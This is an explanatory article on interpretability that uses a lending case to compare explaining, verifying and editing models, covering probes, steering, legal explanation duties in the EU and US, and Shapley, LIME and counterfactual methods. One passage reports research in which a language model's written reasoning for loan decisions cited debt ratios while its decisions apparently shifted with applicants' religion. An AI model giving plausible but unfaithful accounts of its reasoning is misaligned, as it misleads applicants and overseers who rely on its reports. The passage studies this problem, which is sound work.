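# Three Goals of Interpretability: Explaining Decisions, Verifying Safety and Editing Behaviour

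## Three jobs for interpretability and the tools they share

Interpretability is the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. Developers choose how a neural network learns, but what it learns is stored in millions or billions of numbers that people can't read directly. Researchers have developed many methods for using those numbers, or the model's behaviour, to produce an account that a person can use. Whether an account is usable depends on who wants it and for what purpose, and much confusion arises when people don't specify this.

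If a lender's model refuses a mortgage application, the applicant will want to know why. The financial supervisor will want to know whether the model ever relies on a characteristic that lenders may not use, such as race or religion. If it does, an engineer at the lender will have to remove that reliance without changing how the model otherwise assesses credit.

The applicant wants an explanation of why the model gave one particular output for one particular input. "Your debts are too high for your income" has the right form. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call this local interpretability in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, with a rejected loan application as their example. The explanation fails if the debts did not lead to the rejection. A true explanation can also fail if the applicant can neither understand it nor act on it.

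The supervisor wants verification, which means establishing, by proof or by evidence of stated strength, that a model has or lacks a property over a stated range of inputs. Even a thousand good explanations of individual decisions would not establish this, because the next applicant may be the one whose religion changes the decision. The supervisor needs a claim that covers cases nobody has examined, for instance that changing the applicant's race would alter fewer than one decision in a thousand on applications of a certain kind. The worst failure is a false all-clear, but a false alarm is also a failure, as is applying a sound claim about mortgages to car loans.

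The engineer's job is editing, which here means any targeted change to a model's behaviour made through its internals. The engineer must deliver a changed model, but explaining how the old one worked is optional. An edit meant to stop a model relying on an applicant's race can fail because the reliance remains, perhaps through a proxy such as surname or postcode. It can also remove that reliance but damage something else, so that the new model misjudges risk.

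### The tools

All three jobs draw on the same small set of techniques.

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes the result to the next layer. Activations are the lists of numbers that the intermediate layers produce, and they change with the input. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine each layer's arithmetic, and they stay the same once training ends.

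Feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as income or a missed payment, by how much it contributed to the output. The scores show which inputs mattered but not what the model did with them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that different attribution methods can produce substantially different scores for the same prediction.

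A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. If a probe can predict an applicant's race from the activations at the twentieth layer, those activations contain information about race, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

Probes find only what researchers choose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no target chosen in advance. An SAE is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few components from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers then try to label each component by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and many components have a recognisable subject.

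Causal intervention means changing a quantity inside the model and observing whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If a component carries information about race into the lending decision, switching it off should alter the decisions in which race mattered and leave the others unchanged. Researchers often get the hypothesis from probes or SAEs.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. This vector is often the average difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and ends when the engineer stops adding the vector, whereas a weight edit permanently changes selected parameters.

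In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, used several of these tools on a case close to the imagined lender. They gave Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model with 48 layers, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, one typical of White Americans and the other of Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the first group and 27.13% of the second. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, and these split 12 to 10, so a supervisor who looked only at decisions would find nothing wrong.

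The activations of the two groups differed. The average gap between them grew from near zero in the early layers to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then nearly vanished in the last. To test whether the gap could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with White-associated names and steered their activations towards the Black-associated average. When they multiplied the gap by 40 at some of the middle layers, nearly every approval became a refusal. Steering refused applications with Black-associated names the other way produced hardly any approvals. No component in the SAEs at four layers could be labelled as race. Either the information is spread over many components or the SAEs, with about 16,000 components each, were too small to isolate it.

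The gap is only about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 gives a push about 40% as large as the activations, far larger than anything a change of name produces. The experiment shows that the model carries race-related information that can change a lending decision when amplified, but not that race changes the decision for any ordinary applicant. The near-identical approval rates suggest that it seldom does. Tripathy and Buckmann also ran a placebo test, steering with gaps between names from the same racial group, and saw much weaker effects. This suggests that the direction of the push matters, though the placebo gaps were smaller to begin with, which may explain part of the difference. The pattern did not hold across models. In Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba, steering worked best on approved applicants with Black-associated names, and in Meta's Llama 3.1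 8B it produced no reliable reversals.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that the reason given to the applicant might have. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and faithfulness is how closely it matches the computation that produced the output, so an explanation can have either one without the other.

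The loan case is an example of plausibility alone. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models synthetic loan applications in paired versions that differed in one attribute. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rejected one version and approved the other. Its written reasoning for the rejection treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its reasoning for the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither text cited religion, and a loan officer who saw only one of them would have had no reason to suspect bias.

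A single reversed pair could be chance, but across 2,500 applications the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. A language model wrote the paired versions and sometimes produced odd combinations (this example gives a Hindu affiliation to an applicant called Miguel Garcia), so some of the effect may come from something other than religion. Even then, the debt-to-income ratio cannot explain the different decisions, because it was identical in both applications.

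The same study also suggests the opposite case, in which an explanation is faithful but unconvincing. When applicants wrote in a formal tone, approval rates rose by 3.3 points in the smaller of two Gemma 3 models and 4.4 in the larger, but the models' reasoning seldom cited tone as a reason. If an application was rejected because of its tone, the faithful explanation would be that it sounded too casual, and most people would think that explanation was mistaken. A printout of every weight and activation would be even more faithful, but it would convince nobody because nobody could understand it.

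Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate an explanation measures only its plausibility, since anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's computation would not need the explanation. Testing whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not establish that match either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

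They think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge relies on it, for example when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. But they also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model will ever exist, since any explanation short enough to use leaves something out. They prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary across models, tasks and even single inputs. The 3.7-point shift in the lending results fits this view. Most decisions could have gone the same way whatever the applicant's religion, and for those applicants the debt-to-income ratio may well have been the real reason.

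### How the aims came apart

Researchers did not at first clearly separate explaining, verifying and editing. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the reasons papers gave for wanting interpretable models and found them "diverse and occasionally discordant". They included trust, causality, the ability to transfer to new conditions, informativeness and fair decisions. Lipton thought they all reflected a gap between the score a model maximises in training and what people care about once it is in use. For example, a hiring model should promote productivity and respect ethics and the law, but nobody knows how to write the last two into a score.

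Lipton also split the methods in two. Transparency concerns how the model works, while post-hoc explanation concerns what else one can learn from it after the fact, possibly without explaining its mechanism. People offer only post-hoc explanations, and the processes by which they decide and explain may be quite distinct. Credit scoring had already shown that transparency has limits. The American scoring company FICO chose a simple statistical model partly for its interpretability, and borrowers responded by learning to raise their scores without becoming any better able to repay. Lipton also asked how anyone would prove that the explanations European law was about to require were correct and not "merely appeasing". Lipton did not include changing the model among the reasons for seeking interpretability.

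A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers were still judging interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed starting from a task instead. In the strongest test, real users work on the real problem. For example, a lawyer decides whether a set of loan refusals was discriminatory. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified exercise, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation. The least demanding test uses no people and measures a stand-in, such as how short the explanation is, which makes sense only after human tests have shown that the stand-in tracks something useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguished local interpretability from global interpretability, which concerns the patterns present in a model generally, and suggested that someone looking for bias needs the global kind. This distinction already reflects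 the different needs of the applicant and the supervisor.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, went further and questioned whether interpretability was the right thing to ask for. People often want it as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. If the aim is non-discrimination, any method that secures it will do, and people who insist on an interpretation mistake one possible solution for the problem.

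*EIS II*, a blog post in the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, illustrates the argument with a parable. In 2015 users found that a Google image classifier often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice works hard to trace the neurons responsible, but an edit based on her theory makes the model label gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain few Black people, adds more, retrains the model and mostly fixes the problem. Alice and Bob are invented, so the story is not evidence of how often edits like Alice's fail. One reader replied that Google's deployed fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop the classifier from labelling anything a gorilla. Still, the parable shows why Krishnan's point matters for editing in particular, where understanding the model is worthwhile only if it leads to a better repair than new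 data would.

Other writers divide the goals of interpretability differently. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* names three: improving a model, justifying it and its predictions, and discovering insights about the world. Justification covers the needs of both the applicant and the supervisor in the lending case. None of the three jobs in that case involves discovery, such as using a model to learn how fertiliser affects almond yields. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sorts by type of question: describing what a model does on the data it meets, predicting what it will do on new data, and controlling it, which requires knowing what would happen under an intervention. These types do not match neatly with the people in the lending case. For example, the applicant's question "Would I have got the loan with a higher income?" is about an intervention.

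The most practical way to draw the distinction is to start with the audience. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge their work by the decisions it makes possible, and they list who might act on a finding and what each audience needs. The table below adds a last column to their scheme, showing the closest of the three jobs.

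| Audience | Example of an action | Output they need | Nearest job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of single data points; methods for changing behaviour | Editing |
| Engineers who deploy a model | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors | Explanation, as a step towards editing |
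| Domain experts and practitioners | Check the model's reasoning; refine how they work | Explanations in the terms of their field | Explanation |
| End users | Trust or override an output; adjust behaviour | Broad reasons in plain language; an interface for steering | Explanation, with some editing |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system | Verification |

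The auditors' row covers less than the supervisor in the lending case wants, because a summary of a system is not a claim that the system lacks some property. Orgad and colleagues concede that credible claims about the absence of dangerous mechanisms remain largely out of reach, even for models with public weights.

The table does not include the refused applicant. The end user of a lending model is the loan officer, who can override it. The applicant, who has no such power, is one of what Molnar calls decision subjects, the people affected by a decision. Applicants can contest the refusal, or change something and apply again, but either way they depend on the reasons the lender chooses to give or is legally required to give.

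## What the law requires an explanation of a decision to do

How much a lender must tell a refused applicant depends on where the applicant lives and on how much of the decision a machine made. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person, a machine or both made the decision.

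### The argument over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A business may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A business that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. These decisions may use especially sensitive data, such as religion or ethnic origin, only under narrow conditions.

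Article 22 does not mention an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, one of the introductory notes that help courts interpret the regulation but are not binding on their own. The recital's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and the safeguards it lists include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 15(1)(h) is binding but vaguer. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

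Scholars disagreed for years about what this required. Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision, and argued that the GDPR guaranteed only the first. Their best evidence was that Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase about "the logic involved" for information that a business must typically give before it has decided anything, so the phrase could hardly mean the reasons for a decision. They also pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it in the recital.

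Selbst and Powles answered the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it must at least help that person use their other rights. They doubted that explaining the system could be separated from explaining the decision, since anyone who fully understood a deterministic system and knew the inputs would also know why it produced its output. Edwards and Veale worried that even if the right existed, it might do little good, because it relies on individuals who lack the time and expertise to police the systems used to make decisions about them.

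### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided on 27 February 2025, began with a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a woman known in the case as CK because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. She asked how the company had reached that result. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more.

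In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A scoring company therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain by pointing out that another company sent the refusal.

An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision considered that the company had already told CK enough. She went back to court in Vienna, where the judge saw clear signs that what the company had told her was false. The score it had given her showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

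The Vienna court appointed an expert, who recommended that the company disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

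The Court of Justice of the EU did not adopt this list. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it reached for them. The Court relied more on the purpose of the right than on Wachter and colleagues' textual point. It reasoned that Article 22 lets people contest a decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The judgment makes it hard to argue that the GDPR contains no right to explanation, although Edwards and Veale's doubts about the right's usefulness remain.

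The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The formula the expert wanted would have been faithful but of little use to CK. The Court also ruled that the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.

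The judgment only partly settles what a good explanation would look like. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds "and how they have been used". For profiling like CK's, the Court said the judges in Vienna could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, but it left that decision to them. This would be a counterfactual explanation, such as telling her that she would have passed with €150 less in monthly debt repayments. The Court did not say that counterfactuals would satisfy the law for every kind of system.

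The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. If Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" did not produce the result that led to the refusal, it was the wrong explanation, however reasonable it sounded. The Court said the company would then have to explain how it had reached the real result and why that result differed from what it had told CK.

The law gives an applicant much less help in finding out whether an explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to check the explanation, since otherwise a company could make something up. The Court replied that people may check whether their personal data are correct, but it did not give them a general right to the information needed to test the explanation. An applicant who receives a short and sensible explanation will often have to accept it without being able to check it.

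If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law forbids such a blanket rule because the interests must be weighed case by case.

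### A pending change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a business could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, argues that it would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

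National governments seem to have resisted the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that these appeared to have been dropped from an early compromise text from the Council, where those governments negotiate. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that talks with the Parliament and the Commission still had to follow, so the old Article 22 remains in force for now.

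### The AI Act's right, and when it begins

The GDPR right is limited to solely automated decisions. If a loan officer seriously considers an application and treats the model's score as one factor among several, Article 22 does not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases.

Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using the system, takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for judging creditworthiness and many used in hiring, education and policing. Article 86 excludes one listed category, critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person may then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system"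 in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so CK would still have relied on the GDPR.

It is hard to say whether Article 86 already applies. Most of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and it did not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. As the law is written, people have therefore had the right since August 2026.

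In practice, Article 86 applies to almost nothing. The European Union has postponed the part of Chapter III that contains Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. Even if Article 86 does not need Article 6, because it refers directly to the list in Annex III, Article 111(2) limits how the Act applies to older systems. These are high-risk systems put on the market before the postponed rules begin, including every credit model now in use. The Act applies to those who supply or use them only if the systems later undergo "significant changes" in their design.

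So in practice the right does not apply until 2 December 2027, and it may never apply to a lender that keeps its present model without major changes. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court could read the text differently, but an applicant refused a loan in December 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86.

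### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American duty is older and much more specific about what an explanation should contain. Congress added it to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, partly to discourage discrimination and partly to let applicants learn where they fell short or correct a lender's mistake. It is narrower in that it covers only credit, but it applies whether or not the decision is automated.

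Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. The lender must give notice of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide to the rule by the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the provision that it is not enough to cite "internal standards or policies" or to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

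The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules, explains these requirements in its official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and include every factor that was a principal reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

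A lender must disclose a real reason for refusing a loan even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repayment. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". Similarly, if the informal tone in Arcuschin and colleagues' experiments was a principal reason for a refusal, the notice would have to name it. Giving a more convincing reason about debt instead would break the rule.

The CFPB also describes how a lender can find the principal reasons when it uses a credit score. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Another uses the average for all applicants. In either case the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons:

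shortfall on a factor = average points in the comparison group − applicant's points

Suppose an applicant scores 140 points and the pass mark is 175. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 30 | 45 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 32 | 12 | 34 | 14 |
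| Missed payments | 40 | 50 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| Savings | 50 | 53 | 3 | 60 | 10 |

A lender that named two reasons would give debt and length of residence under the first method, but missed payments and debt under the second. Both lists follow an accepted method and describe the scorecard correctly. They differ because one method compares the applicant with people who barely passed and the other with everybody. A lender that named three reasons would give the same three under either method. Even when a model is simple enough to print on one page, there may be no single correct list of reasons for its decision.

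A neural network makes this harder because it does not award separate points for each factor. The lender needs another way to divide responsibility for the refusal among the inputs, which feature attribution tries to provide. The commentary allows any method that gives results "substantially similar" to those of the two above, but it does not say how to establish that similarity for a model with no points to compare.

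In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that the duty still applied when an algorithm was too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. It added in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that lenders using AI may not pick reasons from the agency's sample checklist if these do not accurately reflect why they refused. The agency withdrew both circulars in a notice of 12 May 2025 in the Federal Register (2025), which lists them among dozens of documents it would no longer enforce or rely on. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but neither circular is in force as of late 2026.

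The withdrawal has a limited effect because the circulars interpreted a regulation that still stands, as does the commentary requiring accurate reasons. A lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone still cannot meet that requirement. But federal pressure to comply has weakened. In the same Federal Register notice, the agency announced that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statute requires and leaving more to other federal regulators and the states.

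### Reasons without the mechanism

Put side by side, the three laws give something close to a checklist for an explanation.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, including those a person takes | Refusals of credit and other adverse actions, by person or machine |
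| Who must explain | Whoever controls the processing, which can be a scoring company | The organisation using the system | The lender |
| What they must give | The procedure and principles actually applied, in intelligible form | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons, usually four at most |
| What the person can do with it | Understand the decision and contest it | Understand the decision and exercise their rights | Correct errors, notice discrimination, apply again with better prospects |
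| Position in December 2026 | In force | In effect waiting until at least 2 December 2027 | In force, without the circulars on complex models |

The American rule requires the least detail but defines most precisely what counts as a reason. The GDPR requires more detail, since "length of residence" alone would hardly explain a procedure. The best explanation for an applicant covered by both would include the few factors that decided the case and what change would have led to approval.

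None of these laws expressly requires anyone to examine a model's weights or activations. A lender can discover that a smaller debt would have led to approval by changing the debt and running the model again, and it can often find out which factors mattered in a similar way. A lender can probably meet most of its duties with such black-box methods, provided that it tests the reasons rather than just asking the model for them. A model's written reasoning can mislead, as it did in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment.

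The GDPR is the most likely source of a stricter demand, because the Court of Justice of the EU referred to "the functioning of the mechanism" and to principles "actually applied". The more a lender claims, the more risk it takes. A counterfactual such as "You would have passed with less debt" describes what the model does, so anyone with access to the model can test it by running the model. A claim about how the model works, such as "We weighted your data equally", can be harder to check. An official can check it for a scorecard by reading the formula, but for a large neural network this would take a serious investigation, and the lender itself may not know the answer. Lenders with opaque models therefore have good reason to prefer counterfactuals.

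An accurate explanation can also leave discrimination hidden. Suppose a model rejects an applicant largely because of their postcode, and the postcode counts against people because it predicts their race. "Postcode" would be an accurate reason under the American rule, and a European lender could truthfully say that a different postcode would have changed the result. The applicant would learn that their postcode counted against them, but not that the model used it as a proxy for race.

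## Producing an explanation of one decision

A lender that must give accurate reasons for its decisions can use a model simple enough to read, or it can keep an opaque one and work out afterwards why it refused someone. In an invented case that illustrates both approaches, a model estimates an applicant's risk of default from only two facts: whether their income is low and whether they have a record of late payments. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.25.

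| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate income | 0.10 (approve) | 0.30 (refuse) |
| Low income | 0.20 (approve) | 0.60 (refuse) |

The applicant has a low income and a history of late payments, so the model puts the risk at 0.60 and the lender refuses the loan. Compared with having neither problem, low income alone would add 0.10 to the risk and late payments alone would add 0.20, but together they add 0.50. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, and it is not obvious which problem to attribute it to.

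### A model simple enough to read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should build readable models for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched an opaque model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for a tenth of applicants, no applicant can be sure that the explanation they received is right.

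An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while using different inputs from the model. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in American data, so a second model could imitate the first fairly well using race, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the first model uses race too. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

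COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, is also Rudin's main example of needless complexity. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar error rates. The shorter model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms would contain an error.

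Credit scoring offers similar evidence. In 2018 FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well on the data, and one that Rudin had helped to build won a prize. Rudin suspects that this is common, because when many models are almost equally accurate, at least one is likely to be simple. Rudin therefore suggests forbidding opaque models for some high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least making companies report how well the readable ones perform.

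Many researchers disagree with Rudin about how often readable models are as accurate as complex ones. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) express the more usual view that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate, which is why people want to explain them afterwards. Rudin accepts that readable models can take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies may lose money if anyone can copy their product. The evidence for Rudin's view is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as incomes and payment records. It is much weaker for a model that reads an applicant's letter, and nobody has replaced a language model with a few rules.

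A fully readable model also leaves part of the applicant's question unanswered. The whole loan model above fits in four cells, but the table does not show how much of the 0.60 is due to income.

### Dividing the risk between the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the result. The best-known way of choosing the shares comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Start with a reference applicant who has neither problem, add the real applicant's problems one at a time, and record how much each one raises the risk. The order matters, so average over every possible order:

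φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is input i's share, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

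With two inputs there are only two orders, and each counts for half:

low income: ½ (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.20

late payments: ½ (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.30

The shares add up to 0.50, which is the applicant's risk minus the reference risk of 0.10. The method splits the extra 0.20 from the combination equally between the two problems.

The shares depend on the reference. SHAP, the standard software for this calculation, usually compares the applicant with a sample of other people. If half of that sample had low incomes and none had late payments, the reference risk would be 0.15, and the shares would change to 0.10 for income and 0.35 for late payments, even though the model and the applicant were the same. Regulation B's accepted methods for scorecards have a similar weakness, since the reasons can change with the comparison group. The calculation also grows quickly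 with the number of inputs. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets of inputs, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample of these sets or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, takes a different route. It creates many variations of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to variations that resemble the original. It chooses the formula g that minimises

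Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

where f is the model, z is a variation and π(z) is its weight. The explanation is the set of coefficients in g, usually one for each input.

In the loan case there are only four possible applications. Suppose the real one has weight 1, those that differ from it in one respect have weight ½, and the one that differs in both has weight ¼. The best-fitting straight-line formula then gives income a coefficient of 0.23 and late payments 0.33. If all four applications have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.20 and 0.30, the same as the Shapley values. As the weight concentrates near the real application, they approach 0.30 and 0.40, the amounts by which the risk would fall if the applicant fixed one problem and kept the other. The user has to choose the weights, because the model does not determine them.

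### Finding a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation of a rejected loan application describes a different application that the lender would have approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people affected by automated decisions understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change next time. They argued that none of these aims requires a description of the model's internal logic.

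Many changes could reverse a decision, so they look for a small one. If x is the original application, f the model and y′ the desired score, they search for the x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises moving far from the original application. The search increases λ until the result is close enough to the target. The distance is

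d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies between people. Suppose it is £8,000 for income and £2,000 for debt. A £4,000 rise in income then counts as 0.5, while a £2,000 cut in debt counts as 1. Adding up absolute differences in this way also favours changing a few inputs over changing all of them slightly, which makes the result easier to explain.

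The explanation depends heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for the closest inputs that would have given each student an average prediction. With an ordinary unweighted distance, the search assigned students races such as −0.3, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. When they allowed only 0 and 1, it produced grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. With the weighted distance and the same restriction on race, the search changed only the exam score for white students, but for black students it also changed their race to white.

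This showed that the network's predictions for the black students depended on race. Race did not appear in the explanations for the white students, although the same network had assessed both groups. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual can show that a protected characteristic mattered, but that the characteristic's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that it was irrelevant. They think large statistical comparisons are a better way to find systematic bias.

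In the loan case, raising the refused applicant's income alone gives a risk of 0.30, so the loan is still refused. Removing the late payments alone gives a risk of 0.20, so the loan is approved. Making both changes also leads to approval but changes more than necessary, so the counterfactual explanation is "You would have got the loan without the late payments."

### Which explanation the applicant needs

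The Shapley values and the counterfactual are both correct, but the Shapley values show how the risk of 0.60 divides between two problems, while the counterfactual shows what would have changed the decision. An applicant who used the Shapley values to plan a new application could easily go wrong. Removing the late payments would lower the risk to 0.20, but an applicant who subtracted their share of 0.30 from 0.60 would expect a risk of 0.30, which would still mean refusal.

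Changing the lender's limit would change what the applicant has to fix, but not the Shapley values. At a limit of 0.35, fixing either problem would be enough, and at 0.15 the applicant would have to fix both. The Shapley values would still be 0.20 and 0.30, because they describe the risk, which doesn't depend on the limit.

At the actual limit of 0.25, income never affects the decision. The lender refuses everybody with late payments and approves everybody else. Shapley values for the decision, counting refusal as 1 and approval as 0, would be 0 for income and 1 for late payments. A lender that reports income as a reason for refusal because it contributed 0.20 to the risk correctly explains the score but not the refusal. It should decide which of the two it is explaining before choosing a method.

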